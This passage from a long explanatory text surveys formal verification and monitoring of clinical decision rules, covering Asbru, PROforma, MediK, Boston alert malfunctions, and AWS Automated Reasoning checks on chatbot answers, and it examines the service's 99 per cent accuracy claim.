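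Some of the same researchers then tried a less laborious method. In *Verification of medical guidelines by model checking* (2006), Bäumler, Balser and colleagues automatically translated about 30 of the jaundice plans for the SMV model checker. They checked some 400 properties in three and a half hours on an ordinary computer of the time.

About 360 of these were structural properties, which any Asbru plan should have whatever its medical content. Each plan should be able to start, for instance, and each condition should be able to make a difference. Another is that every plan that gets going comes to an end:

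AG(¬inactive → AF(completed ∨ rejected ∨ aborted))

G and F correspond to □ and ◇, and A means "on every possible path". The other 40 or so properties were medical and came from the plans' intentions.

Keeping track of time would have made the model too large, so Bäumler and colleagues replaced each timed condition, such as "bilirubin has fallen within four to six hours", with a true or false value chosen at random. They also made no assumptions about the patient, whose readings can change in any way. The simplified model includes every path of the original, plus some that could never happen. A property that holds on every path of the simplified model therefore also holds for the original plan. But a violation may come from an impossible path, so a person has to examine each violation, which took little work in this case study.

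One real violation concerned intensive phototherapy, where the bilirubin level failed to fall and the plan carried on regardless. The conditions that Bäumler and colleagues print show how this can happen. Treatment starts if bilirubin is in the range for intensive phototherapy, or if ordinary phototherapy has failed. The plan has two reasons to give up:

- Bilirubin is outside the intensive range, and ordinary phototherapy has not failed.
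- Bilirubin is in the intensive range and has not fallen enough after four to six hours.

A baby may move to intensive treatment because ordinary phototherapy failed, even though its bilirubin is still below the intensive range. Neither reason for stopping intensive treatment then applies, so the treatment continues even if it has no effect. The Asbru modellers had overlooked this case, and the checker found many similar ones in other plans.

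This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier proof, in which KIV had apparently established the same intention. Neither paper explains the difference. The two teams may have used different versions of the plan, or written the intention differently in logic. Either way, the formal model of a ten-page guideline was complicated enough that the people who wrote it got it wrong, and proving a property of one version does not guarantee that it holds for the next.

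Schmitt and colleagues also report errors from their work on jaundice, diabetes and breast cancer. They attribute these to the Asbru models, the definition of Asbru, and KIV, none of which is the guideline itself. Finding such errors is necessary if a hospital is going to run the model as a program, but it matters much less for improving the document that doctors read.

### PROforma and weekly doses for leukaemia

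PROforma, Asbru's main rival, came from John Fox's group, which had worked on RED. Fox, Khan and colleagues explain in *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* (2020) that PROforma builds a guideline from a few kinds of task. An enquiry obtains information, a decision weighs arguments for and against several options, an action does something, and a plan combines tasks to reach a goal.

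In 2003 David Sutton and Fox published an operational semantics for the language, which defines a guideline's meaning as the steps an engine must take to carry it out. Each task is dormant, in progress, completed or discarded. The engine may start a dormant task only when the tasks it has to follow are finished and its precondition holds. If the precondition is false, the engine discards the task. Such definitions fix the order of events, whereas the programmers of the backpack's fault-detection rules had to rely on how one version of CLIPS broke ties.

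In *MediK*, Saxena, Song and Sha (2023) describe PROforma's semantics as complete and Asbru's as covering only part of the language. They object that a computer cannot run PROforma's definitions directly, so programmers have to write the engine and any checking tools by hand and can introduce mistakes.

LISA, a web-based program for treating childhood leukaemia, shows why a guideline must take account of a patient's history. In the early 2000s, more than 95 per cent of British children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia took part in national trials. After the initial treatment they had two to three years of maintenance therapy, during which a doctor had to set their drug doses every week by the trial's rules. The rules were complex, and doctors made mistakes often enough to put children at risk.

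LISA's builders wrote the rules in PROforma as transitions between states. The right dose depends on both the latest blood test and what has happened so far. For example, a normal blood count could mean "carry on" for a child on the full dose and "start again" for a child whose treatment the doctor has paused. A table that listed only blood counts would give the same answer for both children. Transitions also suit temporal questions, such as whether a child whose counts recover will always get back to the full dose. The builders treated safety as a separate task and thought fairly simple techniques were enough for this system.

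PROforma has been practical for other routine care. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a system for people with high blood pressure, who had their readings taken at a pharmacy. The program recommended further checks or a change of medication, and an authorized prescriber made the decision.

### A chemotherapy clinic in Massachusetts

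A published guideline covers only part of what happens in a clinic. Computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts worked with staff at a cancer centre in Springfield to describe the whole process of preparing and giving chemotherapy, including who does what and what happens when something goes wrong. Christov, Chen and colleagues report in *Rigorously Defining and Analyzing Medical Processes* that the work took two semesters of weekly meetings and produced a description with more than 250 steps.

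The study used three tools. Little-JIL is a graphical language for describing processes, with symbols for parallel work and for exceptions, such as a pathology report that shows no cancer. PROPEL uses a series of questions to help people state a property precisely. FLAVERS then searches every possible order of events for one that violates the property.

PROPEL's questions are useful because everyday requirements leave a lot open. The dose depends on the patient's height and weight, so staff must measure again if the figures are out of date. This leaves open whether the figures can go out of date more than once before treatment, whether a single new measurement is enough if they do, and whether the requirement still applies if the doctor cancels the treatment. Anyone writing the property in temporal logic has to settle each of these points, and can easily do so without noticing.

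One requirement was that the doctor's consultation note must be in the patient's record before chemotherapy begins. FLAVERS took less than ten seconds to find a sequence of events that violates it. The doctor dictates the note by telephone, an outside service types it, and several more people handle it before a clerk files it. Meanwhile, other staff prepare the drugs, and nothing in the process makes them wait until the note is filed.

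This defect was real but mild, because the clinic used the note mainly for billing and legal purposes and it did not affect the treatment. Most of the properties the team checked held. When FLAVERS reported a violation, the cause was usually a mistake in the team's description of the process or the property.

As in Protocure, the conversations before the analysis were more productive than the analysis itself. Staff used "verify", "confirm", "check" and "match" loosely, and sometimes the same person meant different things by the same word. The clinic's instructions covered normal cases well but often gave no guidance on what to do when a check failed, so people improvised. Doctors changed treatment plans on the computer while their colleagues worked from a signed paper copy, which could differ. The researchers found these problems without a verifier, because Little-JIL has a place for exceptions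 and for each version of a document, and they had to ask what belonged there.

Christov and colleagues also point out that their analysis assumes everyone performs each step correctly. It can show that a process is unsafe even when nobody makes a mistake, but not that the process remains safe if a nurse misreads a label. To study such errors, the group used fault trees, which trace how individual errors can combine to cause harm. They had already applied this method to blood transfusion.

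### MediK and the gap between guideline and code

Saxena and colleagues worry about a different weak point, the steps between a guideline and the program based on it. A hospital that wants such a program usually has doctors and software developers write a requirements document, from which the developers write the code. Meaning can get lost at each stage, and whenever the guideline changes, someone has to update both the document and the code.

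MediK is a language in which a guideline's flow chart becomes a state machine of much the same shape. Each box in the chart becomes one or more states, and each arrow becomes a transition. Several machines can run at once and send each other messages. MediK is defined in K, a framework that generates a language's tools from its formal definition. The program that runs a MediK guideline and the program that checks it therefore come from the same definition, which removes the hand-written engine that MediK's designers object to in PROforma.

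They tried it with a children's hospital in Illinois, on a guideline for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A child with a fever or infection counts as possibly septic if each of three groups of signs includes an abnormality. The first group covers pulse and blood pressure, the second covers temperature, and the third includes mental state and conditions such as cancer. Treatment then proceeds along parallel tracks. For instance, one machine handles fluids and waits 15 minutes after each dose before checking how the child has responded, while another handles antibiotics.

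The team checked whether any machine could get stuck after receiving a message it had no instructions for. The model checker needed stand-ins for nurses, tablets and sensors, which could act in different orders, such as starting antibiotics before or after fluids. A search to a depth of 300,000 steps, enough for a full run of the fluid and antibiotic tracks together, took about 90 minutes and found no stuck machine. The team concedes that the stand-ins may behave more ideally than real people and equipment.

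A program that never gets stuck can still give wrong advice. To keep the search manageable, the model checker treated whether a child's heart rate was within the limits for that age as an unknown yes or no, and followed both possibilities. In the paper's example, a function named "isHeartRateNormal" returns "true" for a newborn whose heart rate is above 205, which the hospital's chart lists as abnormal. This error may be only in the printed example and not in the hospital's program, but the check would have passed either way because it never used the number.

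In Illinois, somebody still had to translate the guideline's charts and tables into MediK, though the program's similar layout should make it easier for a doctor to compare the two. Saxena and colleagues argue that a language like MediK closes the gap between guideline and code because one text serves as both, but that would require doctors to publish their guidelines in MediK. When the paper appeared, an ethics board had approved the program, which was about to go into clinical simulations.

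### Two guidelines for one patient

Many patients have several diseases at once, and each disease has its own guideline. Suppose a guideline for arthritis recommends ibuprofen for pain that persists, while one for heart failure forbids it because it can make the body retain fluid. In temporal logic, the two requirements are

□(pain → ◇ibuprofen)

□¬ibuprofen

Each guideline can be consistent and pass every check by itself, yet together they can be satisfied only by a patient who never has persistent pain. If the analyst adds the assumption ◇pain, meaning that the patient has such pain at some point, a theorem prover can derive a contradiction.

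Guidelines can also conflict when neither forbids anything. Guidelines for high blood pressure and kidney disease may both recommend the same type of drug, and a program that followed both at once could prescribe it twice. *Checking the quality of clinical guidelines* (2008) distinguishes between checking properties specific to one guideline and checking general requirements that any good guideline should meet, such as never leading to redundant prescriptions. General requirements are better suited to checking combinations because, like RED's aggravation rule, they don't require anyone to foresee which guidelines will apply to the same patient.

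In principle, a model checker can run two guidelines in parallel, just as it runs two plans within one guideline. But the number of states multiplies, so two guidelines with 10,000 states each have up to 100 million combined states. The guidelines must also use the same terms for the same things, and someone has to supply any needed facts that neither contains, such as how one disease's drugs affect the other disease.

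Guideline writers can deal with the most common combinations of diseases themselves. Under the Illinois sepsis guideline, staff ask about risks of fluid overload before giving any fluid. Patients without these risks get 20 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, while the rest get only 5 to 10. Other projects postpone the problem. Fox, Khan and colleagues modelled care for COVID-19 in 2020 and left patients with additional diseases for their next version, although such patients were often in the most danger.

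Formal verification can detect the conflict between the arthritis and heart failure guidelines for a patient with both conditions, but doctors have to resolve it. They may prescribe paracetamol or a short course of ibuprofen under supervision, or accept that the patient will have more pain than the arthritis guideline allows.

### Outdated guidelines and unusual patients

The COVID-19 model also shows how quickly a guideline can become outdated. The team built it in about three weeks from advice that the publisher of the *British Medical Journal* had issued in March 2020. By the time their paper appeared in July, the advice had changed considerably. The team had already replaced a single decision about whether a patient needed more urgent care with three separate ones for general practitioners. Most guidelines change more slowly. According to ten Teije and colleagues, guideline developers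 typically revised them only every five years, although medical knowledge changed faster. Schmitt and colleagues illustrated their proofs with the 2002 version of a Dutch breast cancer guideline, which they call outdated.

A proof about a guideline, like the proof about grocery bags, stays valid when the world changes. If a plan provably never gives a drug to patients over 70, it will still withhold the drug after a trial shows that they benefit most. A team can, however, make the plan quicker to revise. An automatic check of 400 properties can be rerun overnight after every change, whereas a proof that takes a specialist weeks may be out of date before it is finished. This is a strong practical reason to prefer model checking, even though it handles time less exactly.

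The jaundice guideline applies to babies born after at least 37 weeks of pregnancy. Bäumler and colleagues showed that every plan ends without limiting how a patient's readings may change, so their result also holds for a baby born at 32 weeks. But the bilirubin levels at which treatment starts were chosen for babies born at term, and the checks do not test whether those levels are safe for other babies. A starting condition could exclude babies born before 37 weeks, but only if staff had entered their gestational age correctly.

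The jaundice guideline directs staff to leave it without further action as soon as a baby might have a more serious disease. In the formal model, this ends the plan, so the property that every plan ends holds both for a healthy baby who goes home and for a very sick one who now needs another doctor. The model does not include that doctor, so proving the property does not show that the sick baby gets further care.

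## Hospital alerts that stopped working

The checks on the jaundice guideline assumed that its plans receive the baby's true bilirubin level. In a hospital, facts like this come from an electronic record system, which stores drugs and test results under codes. Other departments maintain those codes, and changing a code can disable a rule that nobody has edited.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital's outpatient clinics used a record system built by its own staff, with 201 active alerts, which are rules that show the doctor a message such as a reminder to order a test. To estimate how many alerts each failure had suppressed or added, the team fitted a trend to the days when the alert worked normally and compared the actual count with that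 trend.

| Alert | How long the fault lasted | Effect (estimate) | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | A failed demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | A graph of past alerts |
| All alerts, after a software upgrade | About three days | 859,182 extra alerts | Complaints from users |
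| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Complaints from users |

These figures count alerts, not patients. The same alert can appear several times during one visit, so fewer patients were affected, but nobody knows how many.

### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive. The hospital therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). A rule suggested the test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a TSH test in the past year.

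In February 2013, Wright used this alert as an example while demonstrating the record system. It failed to appear for several test patients who met both conditions. The rule identified amiodarone by the code 40, but the drug's code in the record system had changed to 7099 in November 2009, and nobody had updated the rule. Staff fixed it the day after the demonstration.

The rule itself was consistent and complete. A patient either met both conditions and got the reminder, or failed at least one and got none, so every case had exactly one result. An imaginary patient who started the drug after the change shows how the rule went silent:

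1. Before November 2009, the record stores amiodarone as 40. After a year without a TSH test, both conditions hold and the reminder appears.
2. In November 2009 the code for new prescriptions becomes 7099. Patients already on the drug keep code 40 in their records, so their reminders continue.
3. In January 2010 the new patient starts amiodarone, and the record stores 7099. No reminder is due for a year, so nothing looks wrong.
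4. In January 2011 the patient has had no TSH test. The engine looks for code 40, does not find it, and treats the first condition as false. The doctor sees no reminder, just as with a patient who has never taken the drug.

The number of reminders then fell gradually, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new one. Over the whole period, the alert fired 23,519 times, compared with the 33,293 the team would have expected.

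Checking the rule base alone could not have found this fault. The rule's text was the same before and after November 2009, so a program that checks only the rules must give the same result both times.

### Specifying what a code means

A specification of the interface between the rules and the drug codes would have caught it. Let R be the set of codes that the rule treats as amiodarone. Let D be the set of codes that really stand for amiodarone, whether in new prescriptions or in existing patients' records. With □ for "always", as in the guideline proofs, the requirement is

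□(R = D)

This combines two conditions. D ⊆ R means the rule covers everyone who takes the drug, and R ⊆ D means no other drug triggers it. At first, both sets were {40}. When the code changed, D became {40, 7099} while R was still {40}, so the first condition failed that day, at least a year before any reminder went missing. The actual repair changed R to {40, 7099}.

A weaker specification, requiring only that every code in a rule occur somewhere in the record system, would have missed the fault because existing patients still had code 40. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that trace how a changed code affects each rule, but they do not state a formal requirement.

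Such a tool needs a reliable record of which codes stand for the same substance. The record's accuracy is an assumption about the domain, like those in the adapters of Fensel and colleagues, and somebody has to maintain it. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), describe a rule that reminded doctors to check blood levels of the drug carbamazepine. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, the pharmacy added it to the drug dictionary, but nobody added it to the rule. An analyst noticed the fault only because prescriptions for another brand suddenly fell as doctors switched to Equetro.

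A changed code can also cause too many alerts. One hospital laboratory introduced a new version of the TSH test and changed the code for its results from "TSH" to "TSH3". A rule that suggested the test for eligible patients who had not recently had one did not include the new code, so it kept suggesting the test for patients who had just had it. An unrecognised code causes missed alerts when the rule requires the coded item to be present, and false alerts when the rule requires it to be absent.

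### Lead tests for two-year-olds

After the amiodarone case, the Boston team graphed the daily count of every active alert and found that one had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. It suggested a blood lead test for children aged 23 to 29 months if the record showed none from the previous six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual.

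The log that staff kept by hand had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log did show edits, but a software fault made it impossible to put them in order. The team had old backup tapes restored and found that someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on the child's sex and one on whether the child smoked. Neither specified which values should match, and the system treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The team suspects that an engineer opened the wrong rule. Someone later removed both conditions, again without recording the change.

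This is the only one of the four faults that checking the rule base could have found. A tool such as CHECK, which looked for conditions that nothing could satisfy, would have found the fault as long as it treated an empty condition as false. The rule did not specify how to treat one. Comparing the running rules with the last approved version would have been even simpler, and would have caught the edit whatever its effect.

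Some hospitals have since tried static checks on a large scale. Nine health care organisations extracted 260,698 logic statements from their record systems for *Algorithmic Detection of Boolean Logic Errors in Clinical Decision Support Statements* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran these through Espresso, an algorithm that reduces a statement to a shorter one with the same meaning. A statement that reduces to "false" cannot be true for any patient. Espresso shortened 44,890 statements, and the team found errors in 209 of them, so most of the others were probably correct but longer than necessary. Fewer than one statement in a thousand had such an error, but a single error can disable an alert for every patient.

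### Two floods of false alerts

The upgrade that caused the third failure included a small cleanup of the code that processed reminders, intended to stop variables with the same name in different parts of the program from clashing. The programmers did not intend to change any alerts, but the system produced more than three times as many as expected. One healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests.

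The rules were sound, so checking them would not have helped. The fault was in the software that applied them, and every proof about rules depends on that software working correctly.

The fourth rule suggested an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one and had no reason to avoid it. To make the rule easier to maintain, its builders had the system get the list of antiplatelet drugs from an external classification service. After someone restarted the service's server, a database fault made the service return an empty list. Every patient with the disease then appeared untreated, including those already on aspirin. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams involved had trouble finding the cause.

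This design lets the rule pick up a new antiplatelet drug as soon as the service classifies it, but a fault in the service affects every rule that depends on it. Here too the rule was correct, and checking the service against an interface specification could have caught the problem. The specification might require that the list of antiplatelet drugs always contain aspirin, which a program could test after each restart.

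### How common such faults are

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for their organisations' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Nineteen reported malfunctions at least once a year, including 11 who reported four or more a year. Eighteen had seen a malfunction after an upgrade of the record system, and 18 after a change to codes or data fields. Twelve had seen someone switch a rule on or off by mistake.

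Users had alerted 24 of the officers to malfunctions, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The survey shows that the problem also occurs outside Boston, but it doesn't show how common it is, because it went out on a professional mailing list and officers who had had trouble may have been more likely to answer.

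The 2018 study by Wright and colleagues collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites, mostly with commercial record systems:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mistake in building a correctly designed rule | 14 |
| Mistake in the design of the rule | 11 |
| New code or term missing from the rule | 10 |
| Defect in the record system's software | 10 |
| Moving rules between computer environments, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
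| Change in the values a code can take, or in their meaning | 6 |
| Failure of an external service | 4 |
| Alert text that did not match the rule | 3 |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
| Change to a component that other rules shared | 1 |

In 30 of these cases, the cause was outside the rules, in a new code, a changed value, a software defect or an external service. Many of the mistakes in the rules would also pass a consistency check. In one, an analyst typed 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia reminder. In another, a rule meant for patients who inhaled the drug fluticasone also fired for those who used it as a nasal spray, because nobody had specified how the drug enters the body. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which this kind of detail went wrong.

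Rules fired when they should not have in 33 of the 68 cases and failed to fire in 18. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because users discovered more than half the malfunctions and are much more likely to notice a wrong alert than a missing one.

### Testing and monitoring

The hospital in Boston had no regression tests, which rerun old test cases after a change to check that everything else still works. Wright and colleagues recommend running such tests in the live system after every change to the rules and every major upgrade. A stored test case of a two-year-old with no lead test would have exposed the second fault, and one of a healthy baby boy would have exposed the third.

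Testing could have missed the amiodarone fault. A test patient created before November 2009 would have kept code 40, so the alert would have passed the test every time. To find the fault, a tester would have had to enter a new prescription for the drug after the change.

Testing revealed only five of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection. This figure understates the value of testing, because the collection left out most faults that testers had corrected before a rule went live. Some organisations also had a policy against testing in the live system, which makes it hard to tell whether a rule works there.

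Monitoring involves looking for sudden changes in how often each alert fires. One hospital relied on an external service to judge whether the scans doctors ordered were appropriate. For four days the service's results did not reach the record system, and no alerts appeared. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out from an automatic monitor, which detected a drop from more than 1,000 alerts a day to none.

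Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined five years of data on 226 rules and identified 21 possible anomalies in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert in use for one month). At that rate, a hospital running all 226 rules would have about seven possible anomalies to investigate each year.

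Kassakian and colleagues compared expert inspection of the graphs with statistical process control, which raises a warning when a count falls outside its normal range. The statistical method worked for 154 of the rules. It had a sensitivity of 95 per cent, but only 29 per cent of its warnings were correct. They consider this reasonable because expert inspection is reliable but takes a lot of the experts' time.

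Such a method can miss a slow decline, as a rough calculation shows. The amiodarone alert should have fired about 28 times a day on average. If the firings were independent, the standard deviation would be √28, or about 5.3, and the usual limits of three standard deviations would be 12 and 44. A fall to 20 a day would stay well within them. Over four weeks, though, the expected total is 784, with limits of 700 and 868, so a total of 560, or 20 a day, would reveal the decline. But if the monitor kept recalculating the normal range from recent months, the range might fall along with the alert count, and the decline would go undetected.

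Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six more elaborate models, some of which look for the point where a rate shifts. According to a later paper on cancer registries, *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, all six found the known malfunctions. Finding known malfunctions is easier than finding unknown ones without too many false alarms.

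Even a correct warning may not point to a fault in the software. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic that interrupt the user's work. One of these, which warns staff when a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, began appearing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The rise came at about the time the clinic ended its COVID-19 requirement that everyone wear masks. The alert was also interrupting bedside nurses, many of whom thought that monitoring isolation was not their job. The reviewers recommended showing it only to infection control administrators. The rule and its codes could have met every specification described so far, because the change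 was in how the hospital worked.

### Harm to patients and ignored alerts

There is little direct evidence of how much harm these malfunctions do. Wright and colleagues wanted to classify their 68 cases by clinical effect but did not have enough data. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a 2022 legal article, reports that some serious lapses attributed to decision support systems have harmed patients. But these lapses include mistakes that a confusing screen encourages as well as errors in the system itself.

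A doctor may order a lead test without a reminder, so a missing alert does not necessarily mean that a child went untested. The 850-day gap in Boston could serve as a natural experiment. If fewer two-year-olds had lead tests during the gap than before or after it, the difference would measure the effect of the missing alerts on testing.

An alert that works correctly also achieves nothing if doctors ignore it. At the Mayo Clinic, users dismissed the eight most persistent alerts about 95 per cent of the time. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. They were often right, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of them. But doctors who see so many unnecessary warnings may also dismiss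 one that matters.

Doctors can also respond to an alert without changing the treatment. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. As the title indicates, doctors usually monitored the patient and seldom changed the prescription. That may be the right decision when no safer drug would work as well.

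## Company policies turned into rules by language models

People wrote the Boston alerts, ONCOCIN's chemotherapy rules and the formal version of the jaundice guideline by hand. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text, can now draft such rules from an ordinary document.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that works this way. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of controls for chatbots and similar programs. The knowledge base is a company policy, for example on parental leave or airline refunds. A chatbot gives the advice, and the service checks whether each answer agrees with the rules, much as OaSiS checked a doctor's changes to a treatment plan.

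### From a document to a verdict

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* outlines the workflow, and An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the method. It has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the policy document passage by passage and extracts variables and rules. Each variable has a type. It may be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one value from a fixed list, such as the kinds of leave.
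2. People review the rules, test them and correct mistakes.
3. When a user asks the chatbot something, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables. The question mostly supplies premises, such as "full-time" and "18 months of service". The answer supplies a claim, such as "eligible for parental leave".
4. A solver determines whether the claim follows from the rules and the premises, contradicts them, or remains open.

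The company's own software then decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or withhold it, because the service only reports its findings.

Reviewers don't have to read formal logic, because the service can display each rule in English. It uses fixed templates so that no language model can distort the wording. It also produces a "fidelity report", which scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately, and links each rule to the sentences it is based on. An automatic check warns of contradictory rules and unused variables, which closely resemble the anomalies that CHECK and its successors looked for.

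In the third step, three language models translate each question and answer separately. A solver compares the results, and by default the service proceeds only if all three translations agree in meaning. An and colleagues describe no such comparison for the first step, in which a language model turns the policy into rules.

### Satisfiability and three leave rules

A set of statements is satisfiable if some combination of values makes all of them true. The service uses a solver of the same kind as Z3. Suppose a language model has extracted these three rules from a leave policy:

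1. full-time ∧ months > 12 → eligible
2. months ≤ 6 → ¬eligible
3. fixed-term contract → ¬eligible

A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about leave, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. To test this answer, the solver adds its opposite, "not eligible", to the rules and her two facts. Rule 1 makes her eligible, so no combination of values satisfies all of these statements, and the answer must be true if the rules and facts are. If an answer contradicts the rules, the solver finds no values that satisfy the rules, the facts and the answer together.

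These are the results for four employees who all get the answer "You are eligible":

| What the employee mentions | Rules and facts with "eligible" | Rules and facts with "not eligible" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | VALID |
| Full-time, 3 months | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | INVALID |
| Full-time, 9 months | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | SATISFIABLE |
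| Full-time, 18 months, fixed-term contract | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | IMPOSSIBLE |

The last row shows a contradiction in the policy. Rule 1 makes this employee eligible and Rule 3 makes her ineligible, so no values satisfy even the rules and the facts alone. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the solver could "prove" either answer. The service therefore tests for this case first and returns the conflicting rules along with the verdict.

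The same contradiction affects the first row. Rules 1 and 3 together imply, falsely, that no full-time employee with more than 12 months of service has a fixed-term contract. If the first employee has such a contract but doesn't mention it, the service still confirms that she is eligible. The conflict is noticed only if someone mentions the contract or a reviewer acts on the automatic warning beforehand. Adding "not on a fixed-term contract" to Rule 1 removes the conflict. The verdict for the first employee then becomes SATISFIABLE, and the chatbot can ask her about the contract.

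An and colleagues found this kind of conflict in the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. An early passage denies a refund to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated. Later passages list exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The language model extracted both as rules without exceptions, so the service rejected a correct answer about denied boarding as IMPOSSIBLE. An and colleagues found that the extraction repeatedly missed exceptions stated elsewhere in the document. Catala, a programming language for legislation, is better suited to such texts because its designers built it around general rules with exceptions, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains.

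### Seven verdicts

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, in a copy from June 2026, lists seven verdicts. Most of them bear on the consistency, completeness or applicability of the policy:

| Verdict | Meaning | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | The rules settle this case |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules | The rules settle this case, and the answer is wrong |
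| SATISFIABLE | The rules allow both the claim and its opposite | Incompleteness, in the answer or in the rules |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules | Inconsistency, in the question or in the rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models' translations differ | Unclear text, or two variables for one concept |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | A case outside the policy, or a missing variable |
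| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic exceeds the service's capacity | Nothing about the policy |

Each verdict covers one question and its answer, so a gap or conflict in the rules shows up only when someone asks a question that triggers it. KB-Reducer and COVER, by contrast, searched for cases that would cause trouble.

When the verdict is SATISFIABLE, the solver also returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission prices. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she can't afford it. This is correct at the usual senior price of $35.75. But visitors may pay part of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Credits reduce the senior discount, but using 15 of them still lowers the total to $35.34. The two scenarios differ in whether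 she buys credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, both classified the chatbot's answer as correct.

No other fact mentioned in the three rules could make the full-time employee with nine months of service eligible. A fixed-term contract would rule her out, but without one, the policy has no rule for her. A reviewer can compare the two scenarios to see that the gap is in the policy, not in the chatbot's answer.

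A NO_TRANSLATIONS verdict flags text that the service could not translate. An older rule engine, such as the one behind Boston's amiodarone alert, would have given no warning of such a limit. But the service can return this verdict alongside a VALID one, which then covers only the text it could translate. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may be judged VALID. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but this helps only if the company's software or a person checks that list.

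### The claim of 99 per cent

AWS has changed the wording of its accuracy claims. When it announced a first trial version in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), it promised tools that were "not guessing or predicting accuracy". When the service went on general sale in August 2025, AWS included a figure in the title of *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In November 2025, it described this figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). AWS still claimed up to 99 per cent accuracy in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

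The research behind the service uses a different word. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) report more than 99 per cent "soundness". An and colleagues, in an undated version of the paper, define this as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The tests used 59 source documents from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions. Removing conditions, reversing claims and merging contradictory answers produced a set of 563 answers, of which 377 were correct. Three runs of each answer gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the extracted rules beforehand. The comparison includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the tests date from late September 2025 at the earliest.

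| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations that agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| AWS, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Language model as judge, three votes that agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
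| LINC, another translator with a theorem prover | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 37.4% |

A program that rejected every answer would have a soundness of 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours caution, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was 14.9 per cent. Precision, the share of approvals that were right, was 94.4 per cent, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. For a customer who has just received an approved answer, precision matters more than soundness.

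If AWS's claim refers to this kind of result, "accuracy" is a misleading word, because accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4 per cent. The service identified fewer than one in six of the correct responses.

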